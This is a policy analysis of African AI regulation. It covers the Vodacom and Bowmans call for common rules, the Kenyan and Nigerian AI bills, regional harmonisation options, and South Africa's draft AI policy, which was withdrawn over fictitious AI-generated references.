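The firms also think regional economic communities could help with cross-border data flows, integrated digital markets and "interoperable systems", meaning systems that work together, such as two countries' payment networks. They don't name a bloc or a legal instrument in the announcement, so it's unclear whether common rules would bind companies directly, as an ECOWAS regulation can, or depend on each government's consent, as in SADC.

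Vodacom and Bowmans also do not explain how common rules would strengthen protection across borders. Suppose a lender uses a computer in Johannesburg to calculate a credit score for a trader in Maputo. The trader needs a regulator in Mozambique that will take her complaint, and that regulator needs help from its South African counterpart to get the records. Shared definitions don't require regulators to take complaints or help each other, so governments would have to write both duties into any agreement.

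### The Kenyan and Nigerian bills

No African country appears to have a comprehensive AI law yet, so bills are the best evidence of how much countries' rules might differ. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill would create an independent AI Commissioner, who would sort systems into four risk tiers and could delegate powers to existing regulators.

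Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would give responsibility for regulating AI to an existing body, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA). WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) says the agency would become a "super-regulator".

| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New AI Commissioner | NITDA |
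| High-risk uses | Systems in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnostics, according to Techpoint Africa; WeeTracker lists finance, public administration and surveillance |
| Assessment | Risk and human-rights assessments before deployment | Impact assessment every year |
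| Registration or licensing | Public register of high-risk systems | Press accounts mention neither, but NITDA could demand documents and block systems |
| Maximum penalty | 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both | ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher |

The phone lender's scoring model would probably be high-risk in both countries, so a common classification would change little for it. The lender's duties would still differ. In Kenya it would have to assess the model before launch and appear in a public register. In Nigeria it would have to repeat its assessment every year, and the regulator could block the model.

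A shared classification would matter more for a chatbot that advises farmers on when to plant. Agriculture is one of the critical sectors in the Kenyan bill, but it is absent from press accounts of the Nigerian list and from the European Act's list of high-risk uses. A Kenyan developer who launched the chatbot without an assessment could therefore face prison, while a Nigerian competitor might have few duties.

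The penalties differ even more. For a lender with revenue of $100 million in each country, the maximum fine would be $2 million in Nigeria, about fifty times the Kenyan maximum of five million shillings. Safaricom's Fuliza overdraft lends more than the Kenyan maximum every two minutes, but a fine of that size could ruin a start-up. A large lender's directors might worry more about prison, since the Kenyan bill makes them liable if they knew of an offence and didn't exercise due diligence.

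The Kenyan bill is close to failing. In October, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's technology committee considered the bill's penalties too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on an online bill tracker, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote.

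The committee had a point. As Ngugi notes, Kenya's AI industry consists largely of start-ups with little money that adapt open-source tools for farming, healthcare, lending and education. The bill treats all of these as critical sectors. It would also criminalise breaches of the AI commissioner's ethical guidelines that result in bias, discrimination or harm, but there is no commissioner yet to write those guidelines. Senators could, however, cut the penalties and keep the duty to assess risky systems. Dropping the bill leaves borrowers with Kenya's data-protection law and no dedicated AI law.

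Nigeria's bill has missed several expected approval dates. It passed its second reading in the Senate on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* expected approval by the end of March 2026, and in July THISDAYLIVE ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December. The IAPP also lists a separate 2025 Nigerian bill that would create a National AI Commission, so the choice of regulator may not be final.

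Other countries could add to the differences. Ethiopia's proclamation, which would put its AI Institute in charge, was still a draft in June 2026. Angola and Morocco are developing AI laws, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Regulatory Gap Africa Can No Longer Ignore*. In July, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that South Africa plans to leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies.

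If all these plans went ahead, a company could answer to a commissioner in Kenya, an IT agency in Nigeria, a research institute in Ethiopia and several sector regulators in South Africa. Most of this is still hypothetical, which helps the firms' case, because governments can align bills more easily than laws that companies have already spent money complying with. But a government could also use the prospect of a regional text to justify delaying its own law for years.

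### Treaties, model laws, recognition and standards

A **treaty** would create the firmest commitment. Governments would negotiate and sign it, then ratify it under their own constitutions. It would take effect once enough of them had ratified it, and most parliaments would then have to pass laws to carry it out. A treaty could contain the list of high-risk uses, but the list would be hard to amend if every member had to ratify each change. Governments could put the list in an annex and let a committee of member states update it, if they were willing to give the committee that power.

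A regional model law would give a ready-made statute to a ministry with two lawyers and no AI specialist. The African Union has already promised model AI legislation in its continental strategy. But each parliament can change the text, and a few small changes can defeat the purpose of having common rules. If Tanzania adopted the model's definition of a high-risk lender but Mozambique exempted loans below $50, a phone lender operating in both countries would still have to maintain two procedures. The drafters could separate a core that countries should copy exactly, such as definitions and risk categories, from parts they can adapt, such as the appeals body.

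Under **mutual recognition of assessments**, countries keep their own laws but accept some of each other's checks. For example, a lender might have its model tested in Kenya by an approved assessor. Tanzania's regulator would accept the findings on security and documentation, and ask only for anything more that Tanzanian law requires. The countries would have to agree on who may carry out assessments, what the report must contain and when a regulator may reject it.

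African medicines regulators already do something similar. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began jointly reviewing applications for new medicines in 2013 through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, which other SADC countries later joined. The regulators share the scientific work, but each still decides whether to allow the medicine in its own market. AI systems would need more local testing than most medicines do. A model that predicts loan repayment well in Nairobi, where M-Pesa records are plentiful, may fail in a Mozambican town where traders mostly use cash.

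**Shared technical standards** are more detailed than laws. A law might require a lender to test for unequal treatment, and a standard would specify the sample size, the groups to compare and how to report errors. Companies can follow a standard voluntarily, or a law can refer to it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and African standards bodies could adopt it or write their own.

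However, a certificate for good management doesn't show that a particular loan model treats traders fairly. Standards also take time to write, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because standards were late. An African law that depended entirely on new standards could be delayed too.

Governments could combine these methods by copying risk categories from a model law, using a common standard for testing, and recognising assessments that follow that standard. Two or three willing countries could start without waiting for the rest of the continent.

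### What happened to earlier common rules

Common rules could take years to come into force. The African Union adopted its convention on cyber security and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, in 2014, but it took nearly nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed. The last came from Mauritania in May 2023. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt were not among the first fifteen countries to ratify, and Mozambique was the only one of Vodacom's eight markets that was.

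The convention's breadth probably slowed its ratification. It covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime, so a government with doubts about one subject had a reason to delay all three. It also requires each member to set up an independent data-protection authority, which costs money, and it offered governments few immediate benefits. The low threshold for entry into force helped, because fifteen states could meet it without the continent's largest economies.

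Meanwhile, governments were passing their own data laws. By the time the convention took effect, more than thirty African countries had one, roughly twice as many as had ratified it. Many of these laws are based on European models, and AI laws could be too. If African governments don't agree on their own risk categories, they may end up with fairly similar ones by separately copying the European Act, which the firms say they want to avoid.

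Regional blocs did somewhat better on data, but progress was slow. In 2010, ECOWAS adopted a binding act on personal data that required its members to pass laws and create data protection authorities. Ghana passed its law in 2012 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2013, but Nigeria, by far the bloc's largest economy, did not pass one until 2023. Reformers could cite the act, but ECOWAS had little means of hurrying a government that ignored it.

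SADC chose a model law instead and published it in 2013. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped draft it, and the European Union helped fund it. Zambia passed a data-protection law in 2021, Tanzania in 2022 and Malawi in 2024. These countries took about as long as Nigeria, which was under a binding act, so the legal form seems to have mattered less than whether a government wanted a law and could pay for a regulator.

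Eswatini's data bill, which became law in 2022, gave neighbours a reason to adopt the SADC model law by favouring data transfers to countries that had it. This is the most useful idea for AI. An AI agreement could encourage countries to adopt common rules by recognising assessments only from those that use the common risk categories and have a working regulator.

The African Continental Free Trade Area offers another route. Heads of state adopted its Digital Trade Protocol in February 2024 and eight annexes a year later. The protocol generally supports cross-border data transfers and opposes rules that force companies to keep their computers in a particular country, but governments can make exceptions for legitimate public purposes. Tanzania could try to use such an exception to defend its data-centre rule for mobile-money operators. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect and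 had far fewer when leaders adopted the annexes.

The protocol has the advantage of belonging to a project that governments already support. The agreement that created the free trade area also needed 22 ratifications, and it took effect in May 2019, fourteen months after leaders signed it. That was far faster than the Malabo Convention, even though the trade agreement needed seven more ratifications. Leaders had made trade a priority, and governments could expect their exporters to benefit. The protocol's annexes took another year to work out because the main text left difficult subjects, including data transfers, for later.

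One annex to the protocol covers emerging and advanced technologies, so governments could add common AI terms there without starting a new treaty. This looks like the quickest continental route, but trade negotiators mainly try to remove barriers, and some barriers protect people. The protocol also restricts when governments can demand a company's source code. Governments would have to make sure its exceptions let a regulator inspect a scoring model if traders complained about unfair refusals.

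### How many hours a shared assessment could save

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm wants to use one credit model in eight countries, and each regulator requires its own full assessment, which takes 100 hours:

8 × 100 = 800 hours

If the countries accepted one shared assessment, the firm would do the common work once and add a 20-hour local supplement for each country:

100 + (8 × 20) = 260 hours

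The firm would save 540 hours, or about two-thirds of the work. It would save less if only some of the countries took part. Suppose the eight countries were Vodacom's markets, and the others still demanded a full assessment:

| Countries that accept the shared assessment | Total hours |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| The three in the EAC | 660 |
| The five in SADC | 500 |
| All eight | 260 |

A SADC scheme alone would therefore provide more than half of the possible saving, and the firm wouldn't have to wait for a continental agreement.

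The saving depends heavily on the local supplement. Twenty hours might be enough to translate refusal messages and register the model, but not to test it on local customers. If proper testing raised the supplement to 60 hours, the total would be 580 hours and the saving would fall to 220 hours. A government shouldn't shorten that work just to make the scheme look efficient, because it is how a regulator would discover that a model trained in Kenya misjudges traders in Lesotho.

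Regulators could also save time. One authority could lead on the common assessment while the others checked its reasoning and concentrated on local problems. In countries where only a few people can examine a model, this may matter more than the time companies save. But one careless assessment could let a faulty model into eight markets, so the other regulators would need the right to reopen an assessment and to suspend the model in their own country immediately.

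### Weak rules and large companies

Common rules can end up only as strict as the least willing government will accept, especially when a bloc works by consensus. A country without an AI regulator might refuse to require independent testing, and the others might drop the requirement to get a deal. Companies could also weaken the rules everywhere by persuading the bloc once, instead of having to persuade each government. The seriousness of these risks depends largely on whether countries may adopt stricter rules of their own.

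A borrower in Kenya has the right to ask for a new decision, which is stronger than a South African borrower's right to make representations. If countries adopted the South African rule as a common standard, the Kenyan borrower would keep her stronger right only if that standard were a minimum rather than a maximum.

The usual reply is that governments should agree on a minimum and let any country go further. The firms' request for national flexibility fits this approach, but they don't say in the announcement whether countries could go below the minimum. Each duty a country adds would still bring back some fragmentation. Countries could limit this by agreeing on definitions, file formats and testing methods, which are expensive for companies to duplicate, while letting each country strengthen people's rights.

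Africa's experience with data rules supports the fear that common rules will be weak less than one might expect. The Malabo Convention restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when they significantly affect a person, a protection that many borrowers still lack in practice. Its problem was that few governments joined. AI negotiations could go differently because companies now have more money at stake, but a strong agreement with few members is at least as likely as a weak one that everyone accepts.

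The other complaint is that harmonisation mainly helps companies that already work across borders, and the invented example supports this. A lender in one country needs 100 hours under the national system. It would need 120 hours if the new scheme required both the shared assessment and a local supplement, while its competitor in eight countries would save 540 hours. Vodacom operates in eight markets, so it is the kind of company that would gain.

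Governments could fix this fairly easily by letting a lender that operates in only one country use a national assessment that takes no longer than before. Small companies that want to expand could also benefit from the shared scheme. A Kenyan start-up that had completed the common assessment could enter Tanzania with 20 more hours of work instead of 100. Vodacom can handle the paperwork either way, but for a company with five employees, the difference could decide whether it expands.

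Large companies also have an advantage while officials are writing the rules. Vodacom can send staff to meetings in Addis Ababa, Arusha and Gaborone, where the African Union, the EAC and SADC have their headquarters, but a consumer group in Maputo may not be able to afford the flight. Regional bodies could hold hearings online, publish drafts in the main languages of the countries affected, and pay the costs of groups that represent borrowers. They could also publish every company's comments on the risk categories, so that outsiders could see which companies had asked to remove which uses from the list.

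## South Africa's national AI policy, April to December 2026

When Vodacom and Bowmans published their paper in October 2026, South Africa, where Vodacom is based, had no AI policy and no draft open for comment. The government had withdrawn its April draft because some of the works in its reference list didn't exist.

### The draft of 10 April

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) runs to 86 pages in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. Officials based it on an August 2024 policy framework and 32 submissions on that framework. They called it a "work-in-progress" and left some wording open so that companies and experts could help settle the definitions.

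The draft has six pillars: capacity and talent, inclusive growth and jobs, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, cultural preservation and international integration, and human-centred deployment. Much of it promotes AI through plans for school lessons, supercomputers and tax breaks for start-ups.

The department took "some inspiration" from the European AI Act and planned to regulate AI systems according to the harm they could do. It mentioned unacceptable, high, medium and low risk, but didn't list which uses belonged in each class. It gave credit scoring as an example of high risk, along with law enforcement and healthcare. A phone lender would therefore have had to explain its model's decisions, tell a market trader in plain language that an automated decision affected her, and give her a way to challenge it. The department also suggested licences for high-risk systems, but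 only as an option, so the lender couldn't tell whether it would need permission to operate its model.

The policy would have relied largely on existing regulators. ICASA, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, would have required its licensees, including Vodacom, to assess the impact of their high-risk systems. The Information Regulator would have dealt with privacy, the Competition Commission with digital markets, and the financial regulators with AI in financial technology. The department planned a forum to coordinate them, but oddly left out the National Credit Regulator, which supervises lenders, even though the policy treated credit scoring as high-risk.

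The department also wanted to create seven new bodies:

- A National AI Commission, or Office, would coordinate policy and monitor progress.
- An AI Ethics Board would oversee bias, privacy and fairness.
- An AI Regulatory Authority would audit systems, monitor compliance and issue certificates.
- An AI Ombudsperson would let people challenge decisions made by AI.
- An AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people harmed by AI when liability was hard to determine.
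- A National AI Safety Institute would develop safety guidelines.
- A monitoring centre would use AI to help make public services more efficient.

Elsewhere in the draft, the department proposed an "AI Regulatory Council" and an independent body to certify high-stakes systems, without explaining how either would relate to the Regulatory Authority.

The ombudsperson would probably have helped the trader most, because complaining to one is usually free and doesn't require a lawyer. The insurance fund looks less promising. Its model was the Road Accident Fund, which pays accident victims from a fuel levy and has had severe financial problems for years. The department didn't explain who would pay into the AI fund. A fund that pays when liability is unclear could also give a lender a reason to keep poor records.

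The department planned three stages, each lasting a year:

| Year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Finish the policy, publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks and start on guidelines |
| 2026/27 | Publish the guidelines, apply requirements to high-risk uses, draft requirements for medium and low risk, adopt sector strategies, and begin designing and funding the new bodies |
| 2027/28 | Carry out everything else |

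This calendar was already out of date when the department published the draft, because South Africa's financial year runs from April to March and the first stage had ended ten days earlier. Baker McKenzie had reported in February that the government expected to finish the policy in 2026/27.

### The fictitious references

The news site News24 found that several academic journals in the reference list were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). ITWeb put the number of AI-invented references at "as many as six". Six would be about 9% of the list's 67 entries. But 28 entries are submissions the department received from companies, public bodies and individuals. Six would be about 15% of the other 39, which are mostly articles, books and reports.

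The number of fictitious references depends on what counts as fictitious. The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research* reported that some references didn't exist and others were to articles that had not appeared in recognised journals.

The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal on 26 April, 16 days after publication. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). On 5 June the government announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal so that the department could rework the policy, as SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Malatsi formally withdrew the draft in a Government Gazette dated 12 June. The withdrawal took effect only on that date, two days after the deadline for comments,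 so the consultation officially ran its full course, although few people would have had a reason to comment after 26 April.

In April Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. A month later he told lawmakers that generative AI had been "used irresponsibly during the drafting process" and that the department had suspended two officials as a precaution, according to Creamer (2026), in *Virtue of necessity*. Channel Africa reported that the department's internal checks had missed the problem and that Malatsi acknowledged a "massive oversight". He also acknowledged that the use of AI to compile the references had not been disclosed.

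In September, Malatsi said his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). He also admitted that nobody had examined the sources closely, which gave Whitehead's *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (2026) its headline. The two statements are compatible, since a minister's office can argue over proposals without looking up the references. They explain how the reference list got past Malatsi, but not who produced it. Cabinet had also approved the draft for publication. The department's investigation was still under way in mid-June.

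The invented references don't make the draft's proposals wrong. According to Channel Africa, Malatsi said much of its content had not faced significant challenge. But the technology investor Stafford Masie warned in an open letter that South Africa risked "regulating away" its place in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure, TechCentral reported. The drafters should have followed the draft's own sensible rule of keeping people in charge of important uses of generative AI.

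### The redraft

Malatsi announced an independent review panel in May. Its chair is Benjamin Rosman, who directs the MIND Institute, an AI research centre at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The other members are experts in AI research, law and governance, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel*. One of them is Heather Irvine, a lawyer at Bowmans. Channel Africa reported that the seven members would review the draft, recommend what to change or remove, and replace the faulty citations.

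The government seems to have gone further than repairing the April draft. In July, van Rooyen reported a "radical rethink" in which individual sectors would write their own AI strategies. TechCentral later described the redraft as deliberately light-touch in its coverage of Olorunju's thesis. The April draft already called for sector strategies, so how much the redraft changes depends largely on whether it keeps the seven new bodies. The government hasn't published the new text, and a light-touch policy could drop all of them or keep a few as advisers.

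If the redraft relied on existing law, the trader would keep her right to make representations about an automated refusal, but she might not get the ombudsperson and independent audits that the April draft would have added.

The timetable has slipped by several months. In May the department planned to send the redraft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Malatsi still hoped to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, partly to avoid a long policy vacuum, as Mzekandaba reported in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (2026). By September the target for submitting the redraft to Cabinet had moved to March 2027.

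The team redrafting the policy had a deadline of 30 November, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). It isn't clear whether the team met it, and the public can't check until the government publishes the text. According to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026), that will happen only after Cabinet approves the text for comment, which an official did not expect before March 2027.

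A final policy by the end of March 2027 therefore doesn't look achievable. If Cabinet approves the redraft on 31 March, and the department again takes 16 days to publish it and allows 60 days for comments, the consultation would end in mid-June. Officials would then have to read the comments, revise the text and take it back to Cabinet. If they finished during 2027/28 and kept the April draft's one-year gap before high-risk duties, those duties would start in 2028/29, two years later than the department had planned.

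### Parliament and the idea of an AI act

Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, demanded that Malatsi scrap the draft and accused him of looking for a "scape-bot", according to TechCentral. On 29 April, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* that the African National Congress wanted him to account for the draft before the committee. He did so in May.

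Party politics probably sharpened the dispute. Sangoni-Diko belongs to the African National Congress and Malatsi to the Democratic Alliance, its rival and coalition partner. But MPs of any party would have had reason to ask how invented sources got past the department and Cabinet.

The dispute resumed in November, when officials working on the redraft told the committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs about it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Whitehead (2026) reported the same refusal in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. Officials may have good reason not to discuss the wording of a document that Cabinet hasn't seen. It is harder to see why they couldn't describe the timetable, the consultations or the main choices under discussion, especially after the first draft failed partly because too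 few people had checked it.

The committee also considered a proposal for a dedicated AI act, but that doesn't mean a majority of MPs supports it, and no bill has followed. MPs wouldn't have to wait for Malatsi to introduce one, because South Africa's constitution also allows a committee or an individual member of the National Assembly to do so. A bill without the government's support would struggle to pass, though.

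An act could give the trader enforceable rights sooner than the current process, which starts with a policy and may never lead to an act. But MPs might write it before the government had decided which regulators should enforce it. A short act could partly avoid this by requiring explanations, records and human appeals in high-risk cases, and leaving technical standards to later regulations.

Sangoni-Diko's own views are compatible with several kinds of law. In a July speech, she argued that governance should be a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation, as Mzekandaba reported in *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime* (2026). Vodacom and Bowmans could easily agree with that. She spoke almost three months before they published their paper, at a symposium run by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus, so she was already hearing from other companies.

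### How the paper compares with the two government texts

The Vodacom and Bowmans paper shares many ideas with the April draft. The comparison below uses the firms' October announcement. The column on the redraft has little detail because only general statements and press descriptions are public.

| Subject | Vodacom and Bowmans | Withdrawn April draft | Redraft, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|
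| Principles | Human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, security, human oversight and proportionality | Much the same, plus reliability and inclusiveness | Cabinet wants national standards on ethical use |
| Local conditions | Rules should fit infrastructure, languages and informal economies | Strong focus on inequality, local languages and the constitution | Malatsi wants it to fit South Africa's priorities |
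| Risk | Common risk classes across countries | National risk classes, partly inspired by the EU | Not public |
| Phasing | As institutions and technology develop | Three years, with the gravest risks first | Not public |
| Other African countries | Common principles and terms, with national flexibility | Alignment with African Union strategies and the free trade area | Not public |
| Regulators | Public institutions provide oversight | Existing regulators and seven new bodies | Sectors write their own strategies |
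| Binding rules | Not specified | Legislation possible in some sectors | Light-touch, according to press reports |

Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026), a note for businesses published on the same day as the draft, had already described the government's approach as staged, risk-based and technology-neutral. Vodacom and Bowmans' phased approach differs mainly in what determines the timing. The department set dates, while Vodacom's Ayman Essam wanted regulation to develop alongside institutions.

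Essam's approach addresses a weakness in the government's timetable. The department planned to apply requirements to high-risk uses in 2026/27, the same year it would only begin designing and funding the new bodies. The phone lender could have had duties before the Regulatory Authority existed to check compliance. Existing regulators might have done this instead, but the department would first have had to give them staff and clear instructions.

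The department had also considered principles-based regulation, the approach in the paper's title. The draft includes it as an option that would keep the rules flexible, alongside a "guardrails" approach, a "Just AI" approach aimed at reducing inequality, and possible legislation. The department didn't choose between them. If the government adopted principles-based regulation in the redraft, it would therefore be drawing on its own earlier draft as much as on the firms' paper.

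The department wanted South African AI governance to align with African and global standards, which could still leave South Africa with its own list of high-risk uses. Vodacom and Bowmans went further and want countries to use the same risk classes.

The department was also undecided about data. It proposed partnerships with international cloud providers, then set out "a contrary view" that foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk. Vodacom is moving its main data platforms to Google's cloud, so the government's decision could considerably affect the company's costs.

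The largest difference is that the firms don't ask for a new AI regulator, ombudsperson or compensation fund in their announcement, though they don't oppose them either. A redraft with fewer new bodies would probably suit companies that worry about overlapping regulators, and it may also suit a finance ministry that would otherwise have to fund seven institutions. Reports of a more sector-led policy appeared in July, so the paper, published in October, can't have caused that change.

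### Whether anyone took up the paper

South African and telecoms news sites covered the paper when it appeared, but there is no clear sign that officials, MPs or civil-society groups had adopted its proposals or responded to them by early December. They may have responded in private meetings or unpublished submissions. When MPs considered an AI act in November, the short public accounts did not link the proposed act to Vodacom or Bowmans.

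The timing doesn't show whether the paper influenced the redraft. The paper appeared about 40 days before the redrafting team's November deadline, which was enough time for someone to read it and change a paragraph, but the team had already been working for months. Irvine's place on the panel doesn't show that she promoted the paper there.

Older connections are also weak evidence. The April draft's reference list includes 28 submissions, including one from the GSMA, the operators' association, but none from Vodacom. The department received 32 submissions, so at least four are missing from the list. The list also names Bowmans as the source of a 2024 article in the newspaper Business Day, but some of its entries are invented, so the citation alone doesn't prove that the article exists or that officials relied on it.

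Better evidence could come from the next consultation. Under the April notice, anyone who sent written comments agreed that the department could disclose them on request, unless they clearly asked it not to. If the department keeps that condition in 2027, journalists and consumer groups could ask it for the comments that Vodacom, Bowmans and everyone else sent, and compare them with the changes in the final policy.
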